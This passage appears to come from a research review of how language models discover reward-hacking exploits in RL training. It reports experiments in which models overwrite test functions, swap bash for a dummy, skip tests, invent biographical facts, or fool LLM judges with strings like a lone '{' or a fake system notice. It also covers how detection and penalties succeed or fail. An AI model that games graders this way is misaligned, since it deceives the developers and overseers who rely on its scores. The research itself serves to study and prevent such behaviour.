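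A quantilizer is attractive because it limits how much more likely any outcome can become. It discards all but the best fraction q of the trusted distribution and rescales the rest, which multiplies each surviving probability by at most 1/q. If q is 0.01, an exploit with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. The same limit applies to expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, puts the expected cost of this quantilizer at no more than 100 times that of the trusted distribution.

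A KL penalty is loose by comparison. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply an output's probability by up to exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, this bound is as permissive as that of a quantilizer with q = 1/22,026.

The bound applies to all exploits combined. Qwen3-4B's early attempts at its exploit made up 0.09% of its outputs. If they had all worked and outscored everything else, exploits would make up 90% of the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.001, so quantilizing is a poor defence against exploits that are already that common. The bound also compounds over repeated choices. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times more likely, which may be part of why Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

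Carey adds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the proxy can badly overrate behaviour but cannot underrate it without limit, and when people have demonstrated the unstated requirements reasonably well. If the proxy can underrate good behaviour without limit, plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee. Carey's experiments on a toy car, a hopping robot and video pinball gave mixed results. Agents that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better than optimisers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than agents that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than those agents at pinball, the one task where the theory gives a guarantee.

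Nobody trains language models as quantilizers. Policy gradient has no limit like 1/q on how much more common an exploit can become, because each update starts from the latest policy. An exploit that becomes 5% more common with each rewarded sample is 131 times more common after 100 of them. The quantilizer is useful mainly for showing what the shield would look like if someone built it deliberately.

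### Models have read about cheating

The first premise, that cheating is rare in human text, is doubtful. The web has long lists of agents that gamed their scores, arguments about AI systems that seize the button that dispenses reward, and a great deal of code in which programmers stub out an inconvenient test. An objection posted on an alignment forum in 2022 builds on this point. It holds that a pretrained model doesn't need to try the reward button to learn that pressing it earns more reward than doing the task, because the model can already answer that question correctly when asked. The model only has to try acting on an analogy between its own situation and the stories it has read. If that earns reward once, training reinforces it.

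The usual reply is that someone can know a fact without being motivated by it. People know that their brains have reward circuitry, but few organise their lives around stimulating it. There is some evidence that language models also fail to act on what they know. When researchers tested earlier models on simple games, the models often described the best move and then failed to make it.

But the objection applies even if the model doesn't want anything. A language model acts by continuing text. If it gives even modest probability to being in a story about an AI told to make people smile, some of its continuations will match what happens in such stories, including the AI going for the button. Such a continuation could be the first rewarded sample. This assumes that the policy can recognise its situation from the prompt, that it can reach the loophole, and that the grader rewards the first clumsy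 attempt.

The sampling limit still applies under this objection, but the exploit's prior probability changes. For a model that reasons before it answers, the prior of a deliberate exploit is roughly the chance that the model considers it times the chance that it then acts on the thought. If the model considers replacing the tests once in 1,000 attempts and goes ahead in one of every 100 of those cases, the exploit's prior is one in 100,000, which gives it about an even chance of appearing in a 76,800-rollout run. Reading about exploits can greatly raise the chance that the model considers one. The shield argument therefore holds for exploits that human text doesn't describe, because pretraining makes those rare, but human text describes many ways to cheat a test.

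### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen and colleagues dispute the premise about the penalty. The reference model only imitates people, and an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person would never do X, but an imitator trained on limited data gives X a probability of 0.5%. An agent that does X 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

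Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator, known as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of reward. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event has not happened yet, so the longer one loses weight only for its extra length. If the extra part took 20 bits (real descriptions would surely take more), the longer program would have about a millionth of the original's weight. After the event, an agent could switch to pursuing reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats in total over the rest of its life.

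More human data barely helps, because it only makes the remaining unprecedented events slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training data.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive to a sentiment classifier. The same Mixtral model served as the reference policy, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and once the agent had fallen silent, staying silent added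 almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent moved part of the way to the same strategy. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They attribute the silence to an imitator's tendency to overestimate the probability of simple behaviours, such as saying nothing. They also found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy still behaves like its starting model.

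How much this weakens the shield depends on which part of the argument one relies on. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists within a small budget, but not that training would find it. A process that has to sample a one-in-a-million continuation before reinforcing it will still rarely encounter it. The agent probably found silence easily because it could learn it one reply at a time, with some reward for each. Solomonoff induction is also an idealisation that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify in practice that near-optimal policies are simple. They worry mainly about more advanced agents, which might, as Christiano argued, work out what gets rewarded without first finding it by chance.

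Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when this leaves too little probability to act on. With high probability, requiring a system to stay close to this reference is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

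### Rewards with extreme values

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show another way the penalty can fail in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and ask how often the starting policy's outputs have extreme errors. The error is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, as it does for financial losses.

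With heavy tails, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence. Suppose an output scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its attempts gains at least 10 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it aims for scores above a million instead, it needs them only once in 100,000 attempts for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Its true value hardly improves, because nearly all its outputs are the same as before. With light tails this doesn't work, and if the error is also independent of true value, loosening the penalty improves the outputs without limit, provided true value has no ceiling.

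Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for token strings that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, or roughly one in 10^582. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat.

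The theorem assumes rewards with no effective ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Pass-or-fail graders are bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the coding experiments in this area. But a ceiling doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation. The exploit in the table above earned a reward of only 1. The independence assumption also seems to fail in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think this explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall as reward rises even when the tails look light. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

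The sampling limit may be part of the explanation. In the example with 1/t³, outputs scoring above 1,000 have a starting probability of one in a billion. The penalty would let the policy produce them, but a normal run would never sample one.

### Which exploits the shield should stop

Taken together, these arguments predict a shield whose strength varies enormously from one exploit to another.

Pretraining should do almost nothing to prevent exploits that look like ordinary text, such as flattery or a function that returns hard-coded answers to visible tests. People write both, so the policy will sample both early on. The KL penalty also does little to suppress them, because the starting policy already produces them. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses flatter the user, and flattery earns 0.3 more reward than anything else. At β = 0.1, the best policy flatters in 51% of its responses.

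Pretraining should protect a model very strongly from exploits that need a long, odd string. The string that Kwa and colleagues found was 133 tokens long and averaged about 10 nats of surprisal per token, so the policy would have no chance of sampling it, and a sensible penalty would rule it out anyway. The protection is weaker for short strings. At 10 nats, a single odd token has a probability of about one in 22,000 and should turn up three or four times in a 76,800-rollout run, while two in a row would have a probability of about one in 500 million. An automated search picked these tokens, and a bracket or a stray heading is much more likely. The lone "{" that some mathematical judges accept is a bizarre answer but not necessarily a rare output. The protection should also be weaker if the grader accepts a whole family of strings, since their probabilities add up, or if training without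 a penalty lets the policy drift away from fluent text.

Exploits that need a multi-step plan, such as finding the file where the scores are stored, getting permission to change it and writing in a better score, are the hardest to classify. A policy that reasons can connect these steps with a single idea, whereas the whole sequence would be hopelessly rare if each step were an independent accident. The prior probability of the exploit is then the chance of having the idea times the chance of carrying it out. Suppose the idea comes up once in 10,000 rollouts and the plan has ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the exploit about once in ten million rollouts, so it has less than a 1% chance of completing it at least once in a 76,800-rollout run. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the exploit about once in 17,000 rollouts, and that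 chance rises to 99%.

If the argument is right, pretraining shields weak models well from exploits that require a plan but shields capable models poorly, even if they are no more inclined to cheat. The objections are also strongest for these exploits. Human text describes such plans, which makes a model more likely to think of them, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests that a penalty for switching to a simple plan may apply only once. If the plan ends with the policy writing its own score, and nothing caps that score, the reward can be large enough to outweigh the penalty at any fixed β.

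## Do ordinary models find loopholes left open in training?

The fairest way to test whether exploration limits keep a model from discovering exploits is to leave a loophole open and train a model that hasn't been told about it or shown how to use it. The closest experiments to this had conflicting results. Alibaba's open Qwen 3 models barely learned to exploit one set of coding problems, but on another set they were exploiting the grader in most answers within 200 steps.

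### Twenty-six exploits that Qwen rarely learned

EleutherAI built a testbed called djinn, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader. A secure grader also checks every solution, and the gap between the two scores shows roughly how much reward comes from exploits. The easiest exploits need only a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with ones whose answers are already known. Every problem description contains clues to the exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

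The researchers mostly trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B. They tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback on the first, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. Exploitation grew very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits. In their example run, the gap between the two graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. That gap overstates the exploitation, because many apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that a grader with too few tests failed to catch.

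So a loophole can stay mostly unused through a normal amount of training, even with clues in the prompt. It is less clear why, but the models may have been unable to exploit it much more often. EleutherAI later published a modified Qwen3-8B, and its model card, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, gives figures for the original model on a revised set of djinn problems. The original model exploited the grader in only 0.9% of samples, although the prompt asked it to cheat and described the flawed grader. Those exploits came mainly from three types, so the model seldom wrote a working exploit for most of the other types, even when asked.

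The variety of exploits also slows learning. If the problems divide evenly among 26 types, a batch of 256 rollouts contains about ten in which a given exploit would work. An exploit that the policy produces in 0.09% of those would turn up about once every 110 steps. Reinforcing one type speeds up the others only if the policy generalises from one to another, and EleutherAI suspects Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise this way.

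### Able to cheat but unlikely to

When reinforcement learning failed, EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning to train four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When instructed to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

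The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to use them unasked. Reinforcement learning samples what a model does unasked, so a developer who tests a model by asking it to find exploits measures its ability and may badly misjudge what training will discover. If everything else were equal, under the 1/p rule GPT-OSS's exploit rate would start rising sharply at least five times sooner.

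These models had been fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the percentages are weak evidence about models without this training. The fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, though a few types of exploit appeared only afterwards. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's low propensity to exploit is connected to its slow learning in the earlier runs. The group switched its work to GPT-OSS. For a later study of early-warning signs, it taught that model exploits by fine-tuning instead of waiting for them to emerge in reinforcement learning.

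### One exploit that works on every problem

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, got the opposite result with a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B. The model could overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, it did so or tried to in only 0.09% of outputs, but within 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered correct solutions.

A rate of 0.09% amounts to one attempt every four or five steps. If the rate had never changed, a 200-step run would still have contained about 46 attempts, though some would have failed, since the 0.09% includes failures. The study therefore shows that training can find and strengthen a behaviour this rare, but not that it can find one the model never produces.

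During training the function was always called `run_tests()`, but the trained models also overwrote it when the evaluation gave it other names, such as `verify_answer()`, so the policy had learned more than a fixed string. To check whether the model had misunderstood the function's purpose, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function would raise an error if any test failed. Exploitation still emerged, but it reached only about 21%, and this was a single run.

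Wong, Engels and Nanda used this environment again in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They ran ten training runs of 400 steps, and exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten. At each position, their sampler considered only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so it could not produce an exploit that needed a token from the remaining 5%. Overwriting the tests therefore can't have been a bizarre output of the kind that pretraining makes rare.

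They also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. The policy found its first exploit no later than before, but exploits took slightly longer to spread because the other rollouts received higher rewards, which gave the first 50 exploits smaller advantages. The overall delay was small enough to be due to chance. Partial credit can lead a policy towards a long exploit one step at a time, but it helps little when the exploit is a single short function that the policy already writes occasionally.

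Models seem to need even less exploration to find exploits that look like ordinary writing. In another of Wong and colleagues' environments, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies, and the grader gave double weight to the number of factual claims. The model began inventing dates, places and awards. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a second model could confirm from Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. The exploit appeared so much earlier than in the coding environment that the researchers stopped these runs at 200 steps. This fits the prediction that pretraining does almost nothing to prevent exploits that are common in human writing.

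### Discarding exploits or penalising them

*Steering RL Training* tested whether discarding every successful exploit before the update keeps exploitation at its starting rate, as it should if training can strengthen only what it samples and rewards. The researchers used a perfect detector, which compared each solution with the real tests. When they discarded the exploits, the exploitation rate still rose slowly during training, and the trained models exploited the grader in 0.9% of evaluation cases. When they penalised the exploits instead, the rate stayed close to zero.

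In four of the ten runs in the later study, exploits came to outnumber correct solutions, even though the detector was still perfect. This happened because the researchers counted a rollout as an exploit only if it overwrote the tests and also failed the real ones. A rollout that overwrote the tests but solved the problem correctly stayed in the batch and earned full reward. Training reinforced everything in it, including the unnecessary `run_tests()`. Once the policy routinely overwrote the tests, every problem it failed to solve was likely to produce an exploit.

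So the discarded exploits never contributed to an update, and the policy learned the exploit from similar but harmless behaviour. This is consistent with the sampling limit, because the policy sampled the part of the behaviour that mattered and was rewarded for it. A developer who filters out exploits therefore also needs to filter out the habits that lead to them.

A penalty works differently because the exploit stays in the batch with a low score. A correct solution earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for code that compiles. The 3-point penalty reduced a successful exploit's score to 0.5, the same as an ordinary failure. If the group also contains an honest solution, the exploit scores below the group's average, and the update makes overwriting the tests less likely.

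If the group contains only exploits and failures, every rollout has the same score and nothing changes. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters once exploitation has spread. The researchers reused the same environment and started from a run in which 24.2% of rollouts were exploits by step 80, which roughly confirms the original timing. In a group of 16 with four exploits and twelve failures, each exploit has an advantage of about 1.7 without a penalty. Scoring the exploits at 0.5 reduces this to zero, and scoring them at −2.5 reduces it to −1.7. The researchers could check only some of the passing rollouts, and they concentrated on groups where few had passed. When they scored each caught exploit at 0.5, exploitation spread to groups they weren't checking. When they used −2.5, exploitation fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in their main comparison.

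### Frequent attempts that fail at first

In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B tried from the first step to rewrite the test function, but mostly succeeded only after a period of working on the tasks legitimately.

In the published rollouts, the failed rewrites differ little from the successful ones. At step 5, Phi-4-mini ended a solution with three real tests of its own. Its code failed the third, and the rollout earned 0.5 points. At step 100, its test function only printed that all tests had passed, and the rollout earned 3.5 points. Both versions begin with the same function definition, so the policy had much of what it needed from the start.

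After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini exploited the grader in 99.9% of test cases and Llama in 78.9%. The exploit had largely displaced the skill that the training was supposed to teach. When write access was removed, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without write access. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama because both date from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard in model development. Qwen 3 models had already been through such training and might have picked up a habit of gaming tests there. Phi-4-mini and Llama hadn't, so their results suggest that a model can learn the exploit without it.

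Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in the same environment. The 4B model ended up exploiting the grader in 79.0% of test cases and the 8B model in 75.2%. The 8B result fits poorly with EleutherAI's suggestion that Qwen 3 models are slow to take up exploits, because Qwen3-8B is one of the two models that hardly learned to exploit djinn.

### Larger models and loopholes that nobody planted

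Larger models have found more elaborate exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the large open models GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. They never told the models that exploits existed, and they report that both models found their first exploits fairly easily. But they ordered the environments to encourage exploration, and they used no KL penalty.

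One environment was designed so that no single trick would work on every problem. Its tests had nothing in common except that each ran a command and counted an exit code of zero as a pass. GPT-OSS learned to replace `bash`, the program that runs such commands, with a dummy that always exits with zero. Before this training, the model would probably have produced this exploit very rarely. But by this point training had rewarded it for many simpler exploits, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before looking for one, so its chance of producing a new exploit was no longer what it had been at the start.

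Models left other loopholes unused under the same training. In an environment built from real software bugs, GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test, but Kimi never tried an exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov point out that Kimi was less inclined to exploit at the start and that they had trouble finding good training settings for it, so either could explain the difference. They also mention reports that Anthropic found it very hard to get its Claude models to discover exploits without hints or special training.

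Developers leave some loopholes in training by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training software agents, reports that models in early experiments looked up answers in material the developers had forgotten to remove. On one task, a model used `git show` to retrieve the real fix from the project's recorded history. On another, a model copied a finished version of the code from a leftover build folder. The developers then deleted the histories and leftover copies. The paper gives no rates, so we can't tell how quickly the models found these sources. However, programmers often read old versions of code, so an agent that imitates them is likely to come across such a loophole during ordinary work.

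### Which differences were controlled

Djinn and the test-overwriting environment differ in nearly everything, including the number of exploits, how hard each one is to write, the problems, the prompts and the training settings. Comparing the two can't show which difference mattered, but a few experiments changed one factor at a time.

The cleanest test of starting frequency comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word, using a different word in each run. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% by step 100. The rarer word took at least five times as long, less than the tenfold wait the 1/p rule predicts. The low starting rates are uncertain, though, because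 all the published rates match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" had appeared only once.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency of a rewarded word (Prime Intellect) | Model, task and training | Half of outputs after 18 steps from 1.56%; nearly half after 100 steps from 0.16% |
| Difficulty: the model initially solved 20% or 49% of problems (Wong and colleagues) | Model, loophole and number of problems | Exploits took over in all ten runs on hard problems and six of ten on easy ones |
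| Number of correct rollouts allowed to affect each update (Wu and Tang) | Model, loophole and problems | Lower limits brought earlier exploitation |
| Model family, after fine-tuning on exploits (EleutherAI) | Demonstrations and test exploits | Unasked, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% and Qwen 3 32B under 5% |

The evidence on difficulty is the strongest, because two teams found the same pattern with different models. On the easier problems, exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. To test whether the easier problems were only delaying exploitation, Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps, and it hardly increased. This suggests that honest solutions had displaced the exploit in the runs that stayed free of it. The result isn't conclusive, because the learning rate shrank during training and the extra steps may have changed the policy very little.

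A model can learn an exploit faster when the intended task is easier. Prime Intellect varied the visible task while adding a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the model almost never met the task's requirements. But it took only 47 steps when the sole requirement was one the model always met, compared with 77 steps for a task on which the model could steadily improve. When a model has already mastered a task, every rollout gets the same task score, so the model can learn only from the hidden reward. None of the coding experiments used problems that easy.

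Starting frequency alone doesn't explain the conflicting results on coding exploits. At first, Qwen3-4B rarely tried to overwrite the tests, while Phi-4-mini and Llama tried constantly, yet all three ended up exploiting the grader in most cases. All three trained with the same number of rollouts per step and the same learning rate. Successful exploitation took off at around step 25 for Phi-4-mini and Llama, but exploits overtook correct solutions in Qwen3-4B only after 80 to 100 steps.

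Model family doesn't explain it either, given the Qwen3-8B result. The most likely explanation is that the exploits differ. Overwriting a test function takes a few lines, works on every problem, and resembles the tests programmers often add to their code. Most djinn exploits work on only a small share of the problems, and Qwen3-8B could rarely write them.

EleutherAI has since run an experiment that comes close to testing this. It trained the modified Qwen3-8B, which still exploited only 2.1% of samples when asked to, on different selections of djinn problems. Exploitation became nearly total within tens of steps on sets rich in the three types the model could already exploit, but never became common on sets where those types were scarce. The model was no longer an ordinary one, because it had been trained on documents about djinn's exploits, but the runs all started from the same model and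 differed only in their problems.

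## Which loophole is found first, and how rare can it be?

A grader usually has several flaws, and a policy seldom exploits all of them. Most of the experiments described so far gave the policy only one loophole to find, so they can't show how it comes to learn one exploit rather than another. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against judges with up to 14 loopholes and controlled how often the policy tried each one. It never took up an exploit it had not been taught. Prime Intellect rewarded single words that a model used at very different rates, and concluded that a model still learns rare exploits, only more slowly.

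### Fourteen ways to fool a judge

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared the first model's answer with the correct one. Judges like this sometimes accept text that contains no answer. The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier work, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, the single word "True", a thousand random characters, and a fake system notice ordering the judge to approve.

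Before training, they measured each pattern's acceptance rate and propensity. For the acceptance rate, they submitted the pattern as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge marked it correct. For the propensity, they sampled the starting policy 4,000 times and counted how often the pattern appeared. A pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates and the 256 rollouts in each training step, which gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

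The seven judges ranged from nearly immune to very easy to fool. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B, the largest judge, rejected almost everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of problems.

At first, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore taught the policy the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploit strings. Each pattern's dose was 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three starting policies this way and rotated the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. Without the rotation, a pattern's propensity might have been correlated with its acceptance rate, making it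 impossible to tell which mattered.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four paired four judges with three starting policies, on both hard and easy problems. Nine more used the other three judges on hard problems. The last three were controls whose fine-tuning data contained no exploits. A pattern's onset was the first of two consecutive checks, ten steps apart, at which its rewarded exploits' share of the policy's answers was at least 5 percentage points above the starting level.

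### Exposure and the first exploit

Exploitation took off in 12 of the 33 seeded runs. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of those runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

The advantage of exposure over acceptance looks smaller for predicting which patterns the policy will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7%. The acceptance rate is enough to rule out the many patterns that are almost never accepted, and exposure is most useful for choosing among the rest.

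A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted its exploitability worse than chance. Assuming that the less accurate of two judges was more exploitable gave the right answer only 37.9% of the time. For example, R1-Distill-Verifier, which was fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to check answers, is more accurate than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepts "{" on 63% of problems, while the original does so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. In the earlier experiment that prompted the study, a policy also exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original.

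Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a similar problem with overall error rates. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted one wrong answer to each. In some runs each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one. The grader's error rate was the same in both cases. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong began at about 13%, then fell to 2.5% with different wrong answers and rose to about 16% with a shared one. The 16% figure varied a lot between runs, and the rise was much clearer at a higher learning rate. When the wrong answers differ, the model is penalized for giving one problem's accepted wrong answer on any of the other 63. These penalties add up because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

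### How the most accepted pattern loses

The 14 patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six smaller tests, each with only two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs whose ranking by exposure differed from their ranking by either acceptance or propensity, and recorded a prediction before each run.

One of these tests used a boast and an empty proof. The boast is that the answer is correct because the writer has analysed the problem with "advanced algorithms". The empty proof says that the answer is correct and can be proven with "the following theorems", then ends without listing any.

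| | Boast | Empty proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning examples | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Propensity of the starting policy | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure (rewarded exploits per step) | 3.33 | 1.35 |

Someone auditing only the judge would consider the empty proof the more serious flaw, and it is also the better exploit for the policy. The judge accepted about 21% of the starting policy's ordinary answers, so by the formula for average advantage given earlier, an empty proof should get about 1.7 times the advantage of a boast. But the policy wrote 3.6 times as many boasts, so the total push towards boasting was about twice as strong. The researchers predicted that boasting would take off at around step 82, and almost certainly between steps 44 and 153. It took off at step 60. By then the empty proof had started to disappear from the policy's answers, and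 it never took off.

The pattern with the higher exposure took off first in all six tests. Predictions based on acceptance alone would have been wrong in four of them, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the other two. This is good but not overwhelming evidence, since random guessing would get all six right about once in 64 attempts. The timing strengthens it, because all six onsets fell inside their predicted windows, though each came before the middle of its window.

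These windows came from the 12 first exploits in the main runs, where onset was close to proportional to 1/exposure. In the fitted line, the onset step is roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 2 should take off at about step 140, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 70. This relationship would be expected if an exploit needed a fixed number of rewards to take off. The patterns had actually collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset, but the number varied little enough for exposure to give a useful estimate.

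The evidence that propensity causes exploitation, rather than just predicting it, is a little weaker. With the first four judges, exploitation occurred in none of the 112 run-pattern pairs at the 0.3% dose, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend is in the expected direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Only four patterns were exploited in these runs, so the test could hardly have given a much stronger result.

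### Takeovers and patches

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it becomes out of date once training changes the policy. In three of the four two-pattern tests where the less accepted pattern took off first, the more accepted one took off 10, 20 or 130 steps later and replaced it by the end of the run.

This happens because each rollout competes with the rest of its group. Early on, the judge accepts about 21% of answers, and both patterns do much better than that. Once most answers are boasts, the average acceptance rate is close to 61%, so a boast is no better than average, but an empty proof is still accepted 90% of the time. If the policy still occasionally writes empty proofs, training will now favour them. Exposure at the start therefore decides which exploit comes first, while acceptance rate has much more influence on which one lasts.

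Luck also seems to matter. Two runs with different random seeds tested the boast and the empty proof. Empty proofs took over only in the second run, 20 steps after the boast began to spread rapidly, even though that run's policy started out writing fewer of them (0.39% against 0.59%). In the first run, they died out before the boast became common enough to give them a chance to spread.

To test the effect of patching one flaw, the researchers did four further runs, repeating earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern, and again recorded predictions. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most. The policy had not been using that pattern, so it exploited the same one as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had first learned to exploit. The policy found another exploit, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

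Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while acceptance predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system notice. The judge accepted that notice on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. A developer should therefore check that an exploit's acceptance rate is well above that of ordinary answers before relying on its exposure. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that corrects for the acceptance rate of ordinary answers, and it was slightly better overall at separating exploited patterns from the rest.

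### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. Twelve pairs of runs had the same judge and starting policy and differed only in the problems. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened.

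The judges accepted 14.7% of exploits on both the easy and the hard problems. But early in training, they accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. A boast with a 61% acceptance rate is therefore far above average on hard problems but about average on easy ones. The two sets also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but the size and direction of the difference in advantage fit this explanation well.

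Prime Intellect's finding that the hidden word "silver" also spread quickly on a trivial task seems to contradict this. The researchers varied how a set of writing rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences, counted towards the score:

| What the visible score required | Visible score | Steps until half of outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
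| Passing only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The studies differ in whether an exploit can add reward to an honest success. Prime Intellect rewarded "silver" on top of the visible score, so a rollout that followed the rules and used the word earned more than one that only followed the rules. Lyu's judges gave a pass or fail, so a policy that already passes can't gain anything by writing "{" instead. Easy problems should therefore protect against exploits that replace the honest answer, but do little or nothing against exploits that earn a bonus alongside it, such as flattery or extra length under a grader that rewards both.

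Prime Intellect also tried to block the exploit indirectly by banning words that contain the letter "v", as "silver" does. This made the exploit spread further. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the ban made the visible task harder. The model could no longer improve much at it, and the hidden reward was easier to pursue.

### Words that earn a secret reward

To test rarity, Prime Intellect ran the forest-story experiment described earlier on Llama 3.2 1B with six hidden words, including "midnight" and "Tuesday".

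| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Matching count out of 640 | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
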